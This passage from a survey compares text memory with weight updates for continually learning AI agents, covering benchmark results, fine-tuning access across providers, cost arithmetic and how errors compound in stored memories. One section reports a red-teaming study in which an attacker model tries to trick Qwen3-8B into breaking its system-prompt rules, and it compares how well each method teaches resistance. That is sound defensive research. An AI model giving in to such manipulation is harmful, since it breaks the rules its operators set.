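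On BIRD, the agent overused the shortcut, increasingly submitting a repaired query without first running anything on the database. On the last task in one of the orders, it submitted immediately in all 16 replay attempts, whereas the frozen model and the GRPO agent always ran a query first.

Adding GRPO to replay partly corrected this. The combined agent still made few lookups, but on BIRD it resumed querying as the stream went on. In the other environments it also checked its work more often, for example by rerunning the same test before and after changing the code. In one AppWorld task, the agent had to split a $119 electricity bill four ways and request each roommate's share. In one attempt, the replay agent requested $31.25 from each roommate and submitted. In another, the combined agent calculated the correct share, $29.75, and read the requests back before submitting. The replay agent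 passed this task in 10 of 16 attempts, and the combined agent passed in all 16.

GRPO may not have helped by teaching the agent to check, since only seven of those 16 successful attempts read anything back. On the last BIRD task in the same order, replay with GRPO ran a query in all 16 attempts and passed twice, while replay with SDPO never ran one and passed six times. The researchers say that their observations do not establish what caused the gains. Establishing the cause would require an experiment that forced or forbade the checks.

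### Larger streams and agents taken apart

The researchers also ran six of the systems on two larger streams, one of 32 issues from the scikit-learn library and one of 64 tasks on a toxicology database. Replay with GRPO scored highest on both. Adding GRPO to replay raised the score by 6.4 points on scikit-learn and 4.3 on toxicology, while adding SDPO lowered it on scikit-learn and raised it on toxicology. They tested each system on only one task order, so these results support the main ones but add little precision.

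In another test, finished agents repeated their original tasks with both their memory and their adapter, then with each alone. On xarray, one agent scored 43.8 percent with both, 32.1 percent with the adapter alone and 23.6 percent with the memory alone. On AppWorld, the adapter alone did worse than the untrained model, and most of the benefit came from the memory. Having both was better than having either alone in all eight comparisons. However, the agents had already attempted these tasks, so the scores may partly reflect memorised solutions.

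One test moved agents to environments they had never seen. Memories from each of the other three environments improved success on xarray. A transcript of a melting-point experiment contains no information about a Python library like xarray, so some of replay's large gain there probably came from something other than knowledge of the library. The past attempts may simply have shown the agent how to finish a task and submit an answer. Replay greatly reduced the number of attempts that ended without a submission, and on xarray a memory of only about three earlier tasks raised success from 13.4 to 35.6 percent. A better standing prompt might have produced part of this gain, as it did with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

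The result was the opposite on AppWorld, where memories from outside AppWorld lowered the agent's success and its own AppWorld memories raised it by 20 points. That gain is hard to explain unless the agent was using what it had learned about the apps.

### When the subject or the facts change

These streams each stay in one environment. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (Harrington, Saxena and colleagues, 2026) compares eight methods when the subject or the facts change between stages of learning, mostly using Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off. GEPA and ACE adapt text. Four others train the weights: ordinary fine-tuning on correct answers, GRPO, SDPO, and SDFT, which holds the model close to its state after the previous stage. The remaining two compress text into the model's internal memory, and they changed little in most of the tests.

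The paper describes SDPO as "sequential DPO", where DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the better one. But it cites Hübotter and colleagues for the method, and their SDPO is self-distillation from feedback, which works quite differently. The results labelled SDPO in this study are therefore not evidence about the SDPO that Mirtaheri and colleagues used.

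Each stage supplied 500 training examples. After each stage, the researchers tested the model on every stage, past and future. This shows whether a system can still do an old task after adapting to a new one, which a score-first protocol does not show.

One sequence went from using software tools to financial calculations to biology questions. GEPA raised the financial score by almost 40 points, then lost nearly all the gain when it moved on to biology. ACE showed a milder version of the same pattern. SDFT was the only method to finish with all three scores at or above their starting points.

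Some of GEPA's forgetting may come from formatting errors. Each subject required its own answer layout, and a correct answer in the wrong layout scored zero. A prompt tuned to biology could easily cause the model to use the wrong layout for a financial answer without affecting the arithmetic. The study also carried a single prompt from stage to stage. An operator who knows the type of each incoming task could avoid the forgetting by keeping a separate prompt for each type.

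A second sequence used facts that changed on Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026. GEPA scored highest on changed facts, reaching 0.24 in the last month on a scale from 0 to 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell further, from about 0.30 to 0.15. GRPO learned some of the changes without this drop, but its average gain on changed facts was only 1.6 points.

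Much of this pattern disappeared when Harrington and colleagues cleaned the data. Many of the "changed facts" were only edits to formatting or list order. Once they removed these edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT no longer damaged the unchanged facts, though it did not learn the new ones either. GRPO and the study's SDPO both ended at about 0.22 on changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model. This weakens the paper's broader conclusion that models learn new facts well through reinforcement learning but poorly through distillation.

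The experiment also does not include the most obvious text memory for this task, a searchable list of corrected facts like the notes that worked for Song and colleagues. GEPA and ACE both have to fit whatever they learn into one prompt.

In a third sequence, the model read companies' annual reports from 2015 to 2020 and predicted whether each share price would rise or fall over the next 30 days. Accuracy on future years fell with GEPA, ACE and GRPO, but rose to about 62 percent with SDFT. By the end of the sequence, only one future year remained, with 50 test reports, so the SDFT result amounts to 31 correct predictions, less than two standard errors better than random guessing.

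The fourth test used chains of actions in a simulated Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success on three-step chains from 32.4 to 46.5 percent. Fine-tuning raised an eight-billion-parameter model's success from zero to 40.0 percent. These results do not show which approach works better, because the models differ in size and the smaller one trained on successful attempts by a larger teacher model. ACE also learned from only 25 to 30 chains, whereas the fine-tuning data for three-step chains contained 1,360 successful attempts.

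### Prompt optimisation against GRPO

GEPA did poorly after each change of subject, but it outperformed GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in the paper that introduced it. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that results like the second come from fixed training data. When the test resembles the training data, a prompt can be highly specialised without losing points.

The two papers' results are compatible. Harrington and colleagues also found that GEPA learned quickly, and on the original Wikipedia data it gained more than GRPO on changed facts. But the specialised prompt did badly when they tested it on material it had not specialised in. GEPA may still be the better choice for an assistant that does one job, especially if its operator can test new prompts before using them.

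### Resisting an attacker

The strongest result in favour of weight updates comes from *CLaaS* ("continual learning as a service") by Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026). They gave Qwen3-8B a system prompt with several rules and had a second model try to trick it into breaking one. The attacker could send up to three messages and learned after each one whether it had worked. A program checked every reply against the rules.

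The researchers used 100 such scenarios in five blocks of 20. They could not use GRPO, which needs groups of attempts, so they tested SDPO and two other reinforcement learning methods, PPO and REINFORCE++. The text memory added the attacks and the checker's feedback to the system prompt. The table shows the percentage of attacks resisted. "Later blocks" is the average on blocks the system had not yet reached.

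| Method | Later blocks | All blocks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | – | 27.2 |
| Text memory | 28.3 | 24.1 |
| REINFORCE++ | 37.0 | 43.9 |
| PPO | 37.6 | 49.0 |
| SDPO | 61.2 | 75.2 |

The final scores somewhat overstate the benefit of training because they include scenarios the model had trained on. But SDPO also has a very large lead on later blocks, so training on the test scenarios does not explain the result.

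The design of the memory partly explains this result. The memory recorded the attacker's message, whether the model had passed, and a comment, but not the model's own reply, so the model never saw an example of a successful defence. By contrast, the best memory of Mirtaheri and colleagues consisted entirely of successful attempts. The whole prompt also had a limit of 20,000 tokens, and the memory filled the system prompt with old attacks and a warning not to obey them, which seems a risky way to teach a model to ignore attacks.

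Even so, a better memory might not have closed the gap. Each scenario had its own combination of rules, so details from one were of little use in the next. The general habit of putting the system prompt above the user's requests did carry over. The feedback after failures included this instruction explicitly, but the model with that feedback in its prompt still gave in about three times out of four. Here the model apparently had the right instruction but lacked the disposition to follow it, and training made it more likely to do so.

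SDPO's success here is surprising after its mixed results with Mirtaheri and colleagues. One difference is that Fallah and colleagues kept attempts in a buffer and trained on them again for up to 50 updates, while Mirtaheri and colleagues took only one SDPO step on each round of attempts. When Fallah and colleagues kept attempts for only one update, the final score was 45.3 percent instead of 75.2. The feedback also differed. In the attack scenarios, it contained the same lesson every time, whereas a count of passed software tests gives the self-teacher little information about what to change.

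### One long game

*AgentOdyssey* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) generates text games with invented places, recipes and rules, so that agents cannot rely on what they already know. One of these games, Mark, has a main quest of 17 stages. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B agents 500 steps to play it, then asked them multiple-choice questions about the game's world and their own actions. For the weight updates, the researchers trained a LoRA adapter on the agent's own observations, reasoning and actions.

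| Agent | Stages completed | Questions about the world, % | Questions about its own past, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight updates | 0 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| Recent steps in the prompt | 6 | 26.4 | 22.1 |
| Recent steps and weight updates | 7 | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| Retrieved past steps | 1 | 33.6 | 30.4 |
| Full history in the prompt | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weight updates served as a long-term memory that consolidated experience. The evidence is thin, because the updates added one stage in what appears to be a single run, while the agent's answers about the game became far worse. After 500 steps, the trained agents seemed to have less knowledge of the game than the model had before playing, when it answered 9.1 percent of the questions about the world correctly. The researchers suspect that training damaged the model's general language ability.

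The updates did change how the agent played. With them, it visited ten areas instead of two. Visiting more areas could help the agent make progress even if it remembered almost nothing, but the experiment doesn't show whether it helped.

The full-history result reflects the model more than the method. With its full history in the prompt, GPT-5 completed all 17 stages in 192 steps, while Qwen3-4B completed none and about a third of its actions were invalid.

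The same study ranks four agents across six games, and the one with weight updates comes last. That agent used Qwen3-4B while the other three used GPT-5, so the ranking can't show how weight updates compare with text memory. In one game, though, Qwen3-4B with weight updates and recent steps completed seven stages, while GPT-5 with recent steps alone completed four.

### The same summary in the weights and in the prompt

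The cleanest comparison uses the same text for both text memory and weight updates. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains an adapter while the agent works on a task and discards it when the task ends. Every five steps, the system takes two gradient steps on the agent's latest message, the latest observation or a short summary of progress.

An agent that is stuck tends to repeat itself, and training on the repetition could make it more stuck. The method therefore gives repeated phrases less weight in the loss. If a token belongs to a three-token phrase that has already appeared f times in earlier updates, its weight is

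w = max(0.05, 1/(1 + f))

A phrase the system has already trained on three times counts a quarter as much as a new one.

Without updates, Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 50.7 percent of 140 ALFWorld games. Training on the summaries raised this to 54.3 percent, but putting the same summaries in the prompt gave 49.3 percent. Wang and colleagues suggest that a summary in the prompt has to compete with the growing record of the game, whereas an adapter takes up no room in the prompt.

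The gain from training is small, about five games in 140. The weight version also had an advantage, because only it could reduce the influence of repeated text. With all tokens weighted equally, training on the summaries gave 52.1 percent, less than halfway from the baseline to the full method's score. The summaries also condensed events the agent had already seen, so they gave the prompt version little new information.

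The system discards the adapter after every game, so nothing the agent learned in one game could help it in the next. The result therefore concerns how well the agent keeps to its goal during a long task.

### Why the studies disagree

The results probably depend most on what the agent needed to learn. In three of the four environments of Mirtaheri and colleagues, much of the work is finding out where things are and how to call them, and a record of a past attempt contains this information directly. Resisting an attacker is closer to a habit, which a record of past attacks doesn't supply. BIRD fits this explanation reasonably well, because a useful habit there is to test a query before submitting it, and replay weakened that habit. But this is an interpretation after the fact, and none of the studies varied the kind of lesson while holding everything else fixed.

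The quality of the memory matters almost as much. On AppWorld, replay scored 62.6 percent with failures included and 78.2 percent without them. That gap of nearly 16 points is larger than many reported differences between memory and training. A study that tests only one memory, especially one that stores little, is weak evidence about memory in general. The same is true of training, since SDPO's results were very different in two studies.

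Text memory compares better with weight updates as models become larger and more capable. Small models read long prompts badly, and the full history was useless to Qwen3-4B but enough for GPT-5 to finish the game. Larger models can benefit from weight updates too. On SWE-bench Lite, another set of software issues, Wang and colleagues' method added 2.9 points for a model with 9 billion parameters and 4.9 points for one with 27 billion. They did not report results on this test with the summaries in the prompt.

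Longer streams should help weight updates, because GRPO changes the model a little at a time and doesn't store past tasks in the context window, whereas replay can help from the second task onwards. GRPO did best relative to replay on BIRD, the longest of the four main streams. But BIRD also differs from the other environments in the kind of work and in allowing only five turns per attempt, so its length may not be the reason.

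Which method does better can also depend on the score used. A prompt specialised for the current subject does well if the next task is similar and badly if the test goes back to an earlier subject. The appropriate score depends on how the assistant is used. Performance on the next task matters most for an assistant that works in one repository, while performance on earlier subjects also matters for one that serves many departments.

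### Comparisons still missing

None of these studies updated the weights of a frontier model. The largest model trained during the tasks had 27 billion parameters, and its training did not carry over from one task to the next. The studies that did carry training over used models of nine billion parameters or fewer. Several also switched reasoning off, so they show little about models that plan at length before acting.

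*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests frontier models with text memory and frozen weights. It runs 17 combinations of models and agent software on 120 professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the levels and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks. Frontier agents with text memories therefore have plenty of room to improve, but these results can't show whether weight updates would help.

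The comparison by Mirtaheri and colleagues also leaves out every memory method that summarises or retrieves. A fair comparison would include ACE and a good retrieval system alongside raw replay. It would also run for several hundred tasks, long enough for replay to lose most of its history, and give each method the same amount of compute.

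## Access and cost, from black-box APIs to open weights

All the weight updates in the comparisons above ran on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The strongest models are available only through their developers' services, so for many operators the choice between text memory and weight updates depends first on what the provider allows, and then on the price.

### Four levels of access

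| Access | What the operator controls | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box API | The text sent to the model | Raw replay, Dynamic Cheatsheet, ACE, GEPA |
| Provider's fine-tuning service | Training examples and a few settings | Occasional retraining of a model that the provider keeps |
| Hosted training of an open-weight model | The model and training method, and on some services each gradient step | LoRA adapters, GRPO, TTT-Discover |
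| Own copy of the weights | Everything | Dynamic evaluation, SDPO, layers that update themselves |

Some memory methods need the service to return slightly more than text. TF-TTCL, for example, picks the solution with the lowest perplexity, so it also needs token probabilities.

Hosted training services differ in the models they offer and the control they give customers. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* describes LoRA training, full training and distillation from a larger model, for open models such as Llama 3.1. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists seven Llama models of up to 90 billion weights. On both services, the customer uploads examples and waits for a finished model. Tinker, the Thinking Machines service that Yuksekgonul and colleagues used for TTT-Discover, gives finer control because the customer can request each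 gradient step.

Operators with their own copy of the weights can also choose which matrices to update, what precision to store them at and when to restore them. This needn't require a large cluster. Saka ran all the experiments on two H100 chips in about 19 GPU-hours.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google allow

AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (November 2024) described Bedrock, Amazon's platform for running models, as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In July 2026, Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from March 2024, was still the only Claude model on AWS's fine-tuning list. Operators therefore appear to be able to adapt current Claude models only through text.

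OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July it excluded those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs from 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models shut down when their base models do, which is 14 January for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last possible day will have about nine days to use the model, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity for longer.

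The models that customers could fine-tune through OpenAI's API were already old. Supervised fine-tuning covered only versions of GPT-4.1, and reinforcement learning covered only o4-mini, according to a customer's post in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*. Microsoft has kept training open on its Foundry platform for existing customers of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, according to *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

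Google is still expanding its tuning service. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, supervised fine-tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026. Google Cloud announced in the autumn that reinforcement learning for Gemini models is in preview. Customers can define the rewards in Python or have another model assign them. The November announcements of the Gemini 4 models don't mention tuning.

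Google trains an adapter of the size the customer chooses and keeps the weights. Google Cloud excludes tuning from the guarantees in its service agreements, and under the default quota it promises each project only one tuning job at a time.

Text memory works with current models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and some of them also provide tools for it. Google's Memory Bank extracts memories from conversations, retrieves them using embeddings and keeps a revision history. Anthropic introduced a memory tool in September 2025 that lets Claude read and edit files in storage the developer controls. OpenAI's API stores responses for 30 days by default, according to its *Supervised fine-tuning*, but developers still have to decide what to put back into later prompts. OpenAI scheduled its storage of reusable prompts for developers to shut down on 30 November 2026, and advises developers to keep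 such text in their own code.

### Why a fine-tuning job is not an update after every query

A gradient step on one's own copy of a model takes a moment, and the next query can use the result immediately. A fine-tuning job is a much larger unit of work. On OpenAI's service it has four stages:

1. The customer prepares a file of at least ten examples with correct answers. OpenAI recommends starting with 50.
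2. The customer uploads the file and chooses a base model and settings.
3. OpenAI trains the model, which takes minutes or hours.
4. The service returns a new model name, and the customer's application has to start using it.

Much of the time a fine-tuning job takes can be overhead. The job recorded in OpenAI's guide trained on only 1,700 tokens, counting all ten passes through the data, yet took about 15 minutes from creation to completion. Saka's dynamic evaluation takes about 250 gradient steps over a 32,000-token book. Running each step as a separate 15-minute job would take more than 60 hours, and OpenAI's ten-example minimum rules out training on one passage at a time anyway.

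Google Cloud's *Use continuous tuning for Gemini models* describes another separate job, which starts from a model the customer has already tuned, trains it on more data and creates a new version. The name "continuous tuning" suggests something closer to dynamic evaluation, but the weights don't change between jobs. An operator could run such a job every night or after every thousand queries. Anything discovered between jobs would have to wait for the next one or go into a text memory.

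### What a text memory costs

A memory of m tokens adds m tokens of input to every query. If the curator then reads r tokens and writes w tokens, the extra cost per query is

m·p_in + r·p_in + w·p_out

where p_in and p_out are the prices of an input token and an output token. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 per million input tokens and $3.75 per million output tokens, and both prices double on 1 January 2027, as the data-training company Enterprise DNA reports. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* gives the same new rates, $1.50 and $7.50.

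At the 2027 prices, reading a 5,000-token memory costs $7.50 per thousand queries. Curation can cost much more. If the curator reads the memory and a 2,000-token attempt after every query, then writes a 200-token addition, as ACE's curator might, curation costs $12 per thousand queries. If it instead rewrites all 5,000 tokens, as in Dynamic Cheatsheet, curation costs $48, because output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

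Suzgun and colleagues report the average number of tokens that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used on AIME 2024:

| Method | Tokens | Compared with empty memory |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 370 | 0.7 times |
| Full prompt, empty memory | 494 | 1 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, retrieval | 1,035 | 2.1 times |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, cumulative | 1,831 | 3.7 times |

Suzgun and colleagues don't state whether their token counts cover input, output or both, or whether they include the curator's work. The counts look too small to include everything, since a memory near the prompt's limit of 2,500 words would take up about 3,000 tokens, and both the generator and the curator have to read it. If the counts cover only output, total token use was considerably higher. Suzgun and colleagues argue that memory eventually saves tokens because the model stops working out the same methods again. That is plausible for the Game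 of 24, where a stored program replaces pages of arithmetic, but their AIME figures show an increase.

Zhang and colleagues give clearer token counts for ADAMEM on ALFWorld. The agent used 2,100 tokens per step without a memory, 3,800 when it read a past attempt at every step, and 6,000 when it also wrote a new strategy at every step. Its success rate rose with each addition, but the most successful version used nearly three times as many tokens per step as the agent without a memory.

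Prompt caching can remove most of the cost of reading a text memory. The provider stores the model's internal results for the start of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts with exactly the same text. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google Cloud charges $1.50 per million ordinary input tokens and $0.15 per million cached ones. Caching therefore lowers the cost of reading the 5,000-token memory from $7.50 to $0.75 per thousand queries.

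The saving depends on how often the memory changes. From 12 January 2027, storing text in the cache will cost 1.25 times the normal input price on Gemini 4 models. If reading it back costs a tenth of the normal price, as on Gemini 3.5 Flash, then a memory that stays the same for k queries costs, as a share of the uncached price,

(1.25 + 0.1(k − 1)) / k

This comes to 125 percent for k = 1, 68 percent for k = 2 and 22 percent for k = 10. Caching a memory that the curator rewrites after every query therefore costs more than not caching it. Adding entries at the end is cheaper because the earlier text remains a valid prefix, and this suits raw replay while there is room for new entries. Retrieving different entries for each query changes the prefix, so the cached memory can't be reused. Gemini 4 caches only shared prefixes of at least 4,096 tokens, so a short memory is cached only if the instructions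 before it are long enough for the two together to reach that minimum.

### What weight updates cost

The backward pass that computes a gradient usually takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Updating every weight after every chunk therefore roughly triples the computation needed to read a text. Rannen-Triki and colleagues reduced this by updating only after every n-th chunk, which takes about 1 + 2/n times the computation of the forward passes alone. With n = 8, the overhead is 25 percent, but less frequent updates also improved predictions less.

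Saka measured a running time 1.34 to 1.49 times that of the frozen model. This is much less than triple because the backward pass covers only the last quarter of the blocks and computes weight gradients for just one matrix in each.

However, the frozen baseline was probably slow. For each chunk of 128 tokens, Saka's procedure reprocesses the preceding 2,048 tokens, so each token passes through the model about 17 times. A normal server stores the keys and values of earlier tokens and processes each token only once. If the frozen model ran the same way as Saka's procedure, as seems likely, the measured ratio shows the time added by the gradient steps but understates the slowdown compared with a normal server.

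Dynamic evaluation can also reuse stored keys and values, even though an earlier version of the weights produced them. Rannen-Triki and colleagues found that this worked as well as reprocessing the text with the updated weights and needed far less computation.

Updates also take memory. Adam and AdamW, the most common optimisers, keep two running averages for every weight they train. For a model with a billion weights, this optimiser state takes up 8 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. Shortening the window of Rannen-Triki and colleagues' billion-weight model from 2,048 to 512 tokens saves only about 0.3 gigabytes of keys and values at 16-bit precision. They claim that replacing a long window with updates saves memory, though it sometimes takes more computation. This can be true of total memory only if the optimiser state is small, for instance because the system trains a LoRA adapter. Saka's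 plain gradient steps need no optimiser state.

An operator who adapts a model separately for each user also has to store and serve the resulting weights. For a model with 32 blocks, each containing seven 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, a rank-32 adapter covering every matrix has about 59 million numbers. That is 117 megabytes per user at 16-bit precision, or about 1.2 terabytes for 10,000 users. Saka's method updates 453 million weights of Qwen3-8B directly, which would take up about 9 terabytes for the same number of users.

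Adapters are also easier to serve. For an input z, a layer with user u's adapter returns

Wz + B_u(A_u z)

where A_u and B_u are the adapter's two thin matrices. The server can compute Wz for many users in one batch and then add each user's small term. If every user has a different W, most of that sharing is lost. Either way, updates limit prompt caching. Changed weights produce different keys and values in later layers, so one user's cached prompt can't serve another, and each new update makes the old cache out of date.

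### A break-even example

Suppose an operator can either put a 5,000-token memory in every prompt or train an adapter on the same experience and leave the memory out. The training set has 500 examples of 2,000 tokens each, a million tokens in total, and the service makes four passes through it. Google bills for the tokens in the dataset multiplied by the number of passes, so the operator pays for four million training tokens. Queries to a tuned model cost the same as queries to the original, so the example includes no extra charge for serving.

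Let D be the number of tokens in the training set, E the number of passes and t the price per training token. Over N queries, the memory costs N·m·p and one round of training costs D·E·t, where p is the price of reading a memory token. The two are equal at

N* = D·E·t / (m·p)

The main uncertainty is t. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI* listed a price of $1 per million training tokens for a Gemini 2.0 model in 2025. Current models may cost more, so the table also shows a hypothetical price of $5. The cached price assumes the same 90 percent discount as for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

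| Price of reading the memory, per million tokens | Memory cost per 1,000 queries | Break-even, training at $1 | Break-even, training at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.75 (December 2026) | $3.75 | 1,067 queries | 5,333 queries |
| $1.50 (from January 2027) | $7.50 | 533 queries | 2,667 queries |
| $0.15 (from January 2027, cached) | $0.75 | 5,333 queries | 26,667 queries |

If the operator retrains every 1,000 queries at the lower price, each round costs $4. In December 2026 the uncached memory costs almost the same. From January the adapter is cheaper than the uncached memory, but the cached memory costs a fifth as much as the adapter. At the higher training price, the memory is cheaper than the adapter in every row.

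These figures leave out the curator, which can cost more than reading the memory. If the curator rewrites the whole memory after every query, the uncached memory costs $55.50 per thousand queries at 2027 prices, and an adapter trained at $1 per million tokens pays for itself after 72 queries. An operator can avoid most of the curator's cost by having it write short additions instead, or by running it once per batch.

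They also assume that the training examples already exist. In reinforcement learning, the model has to produce them. Mirtaheri and colleagues used 32 attempts per task. At 2,000 output tokens per attempt and 2027 prices, generating that many attempts costs $0.48 per task, or $480 for 1,000 tasks, which is 120 times the price of the training in the example. A memory avoids this expense by storing the one attempt the agent had to make anyway.

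The two costs cross only because the training set has a fixed size. If every query added 2,000 tokens to be trained on four times, training would cost $0.008 per query at the lower price, and reading the memory uncached would cost $0.0075. Both totals would then grow in proportion to the number of queries, so the cheaper option would stay cheaper. The calculation also leaves out usefulness, which often differs between the two methods in the direct comparisons.

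### Training-Free GRPO

*Training-Free Group Relative Policy Optimization*, published by a team at Tencent in October 2025, makes the best-known claim that text memory costs less than weight updates. Its method follows the structure of GRPO but changes text instead of weights. The model attempts each practice problem several times, compares the better attempts with the worse ones and writes down what made the difference. It then updates a list of lessons by adding, editing or deleting entries, and this list goes into later prompts.

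With 100 practice problems, the method raised DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus from 80.0 to 82.7 percent on AIME 2024 and from 67.9 to 73.3 percent on AIME 2025. The team put the cost of learning at about $18, compared with about $10,000 to train ReTool, a version of Qwen2.5-32B that learned to use code through reinforcement learning. The ReTool figure is based on 20,000 GPU-hours at $0.50 each.

The $18 paid for an improvement of a few points in a strong model, while the $10,000 paid for most of a weaker model's ability at these problems. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus is far larger than the trained ReTool model and already scored higher before it had written any lessons. The comparison is useful to an operator who can choose either model, but it doesn't show that text learning is 500 times cheaper than training the same model to the same standard.

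High volume also changes which method is cheaper. The team estimated about $0.02 per problem for DeepSeek with its lessons and $0.005 for ReTool on rented chips that are kept busy. At a saving of $0.015 per problem, ReTool would recover its higher training cost after about 665,000 problems, ignoring its lower accuracy. Much of that saving comes from ReTool's smaller model rather than from leaving lessons out of the prompt.

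### Waiting for the last update

An adapter trained in advance adds little or no delay to an answer. The delay from a text memory depends on when the curator runs. With the cumulative version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, the user waits for the curator only if another question follows immediately, but with the retrieval version the user waits for it before every answer. Shorter prompts can offset some of the delay from the extra calls. Zhang and colleagues measured 16 percent lower latency for ADAMEM than for a method that put a full past attempt in the prompt, because the model had less text to process.

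Throughput suffers more, because queries must run one at a time if each has to wait for what the system learned from the one before. If an answer takes ten seconds and an update takes five, a thousand queries take more than four hours. A frozen model that handles 50 queries at once would finish in 200 seconds. Suzgun and colleagues acknowledge that the sequential design of Dynamic Cheatsheet makes it hard to use for large batches, and the same applies to a gradient step after every query.

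Working in sequence can also mean paying full price. Google charges half the normal rate for requests that can wait, which it aims to finish within 24 hours. A thousand independent queries can be submitted together at this rate, but 30 exam questions that each depend on the one before must be submitted one at a time, which could take a month.

A compromise is to answer a batch of queries with the same memory or weights and then update once. With batches of 50, the thousand queries take about five minutes. Gradients from the same starting weights can be averaged, and ordinary code can merge new entries into an itemised memory like ACE's, but fifty rewrites of one document are much harder to reconcile. Batching also delays learning, because no query benefits from the others in its batch. That matters little over a thousand queries, but the xarray stream of Mirtaheri and colleagues has only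 22 tasks, so with batches of 50 it would end before the first update.

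## Errors that build up, and how they are undone

Suppose the curator in the database example had noted that prices are in cents without specifying "Electronics". The note would be right for the question it came from but wrong for Office Products, where prices are in dollars.

In a text memory, this one omission can lead to more errors. Given a question about the average price of an office chair, the system retrieves the note because it mentions prices, and the agent divides by 100. If a grader rejects the answer, the agent can correct the note. Without a grader, as in Dynamic Cheatsheet, the attempt looks like a success. The system stores it, the note's use count goes up, and the curator may add a broader entry saying that all prices in the database are in cents. The memory would then hold two notes and a worked example that agree but all come from the same mistake.

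In the weight loop, the same mistake can train the model to divide Office Products prices by 100. No part of the adapter corresponds to the note. Every number in the adapter also reflects training on the other questions, so an operator who notices a wrong chair price can't look up which question caused it.

### How stored errors spread

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, measured this copying, mostly with GPT-4o-mini. The more closely a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, right or wrong. They tested each storage policy on an agent that predicts a car's path. They ran it once with the agent's own past predictions in the retrieved examples, and once with those predictions replaced by the correct paths. When the agent stored every attempt, the gap between the two runs widened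 over time. A second agent, which queries hospital records, answered 13.0 percent of questions correctly when it stored every attempt, 16.9 percent with a fixed set of correct examples, and 38.9 percent when it stored only attempts that matched the known answer.

An old error can also reappear in a new rule when a faulty rule shapes an attempt and the agent later derives a new rule from the record of that attempt. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They compared two agents that wrote guidance for the current task from past attempts. One discarded the guidance after use, and the other stored it for later tasks. Discarding it raised Llama-4-Scout's success on ALFWorld from 26.7 to 54.7 percent, and the other three combinations of model and benchmark gained between 3 and 12 points.

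This shows that storing the guidance did harm, but not that inherited errors caused the harm. Wang and colleagues' evidence for inherited errors is only a correlation. They flagged rules whose presence was associated with lower success, and in most of the six settings, rules descended from a flagged rule were flagged more often. Hard tasks could produce the same pattern. If the agent retrieves a rule mainly on hard tasks, that rule looks harmful, and so do the new rules the agent writes during those tasks.

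A more controlled test comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared raw and distilled memories on AppWorld. They had GPT-5.4 update a memory after every grid puzzle and varied what the update could do:

| What each update could do | Accuracy, percent |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2 |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0 |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0 |
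| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0 |
| Keep the raw attempts and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Forbidding rewrites gained 6.8 points, and hiding the old entries from the model as it wrote new ones gained another 20. Most of the avoidable damage in this test therefore came from old lessons influencing new ones, as error reproduction predicts. The researchers, however, call rewriting the most damaging single component.

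In the study's most striking case, GPT-5.4 began with 19 puzzles it could solve without a memory. After ten rounds of updating a memory from the correct solutions to those puzzles, it solved only about half of them. Part of this drop may come from choosing puzzles the model had done well on. In a repeat with ten runs on 33 puzzles, which gives a fairer estimate, average accuracy fell from 58.5 to 38.5 percent. When the model instead wrote its lessons from all 19 original solutions at once, it still solved all 19 puzzles.

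Letting a capable agent manage the memory didn't prevent the decline. Four models worked in a coding agent that could inspect, revise and delete any entry. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without a memory, peaked at 80, and fell to 68 by step 400. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 28 percent to 40 and then to 18, and Claude Sonnet 5 from 40 to 58 and then to 48. Picking out the peaks afterwards exaggerates these falls, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below their starting scores.

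### Entries that go out of date

An entry can be correct when the curator writes it and become wrong later. If a migration converts the Electronics prices to dollars, the original note becomes false even though nobody has edited it. The entry's good record then makes it look more reliable to the operator than it is.

Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes an entry once the agent has used it several times and the average result falls below a threshold. Suppose the cents note has helped 40 times when the migration happens, and the threshold is one half. Even if every later use fails, the average reaches the threshold only after 40 failures. An average over only the last ten uses would reach it after five.

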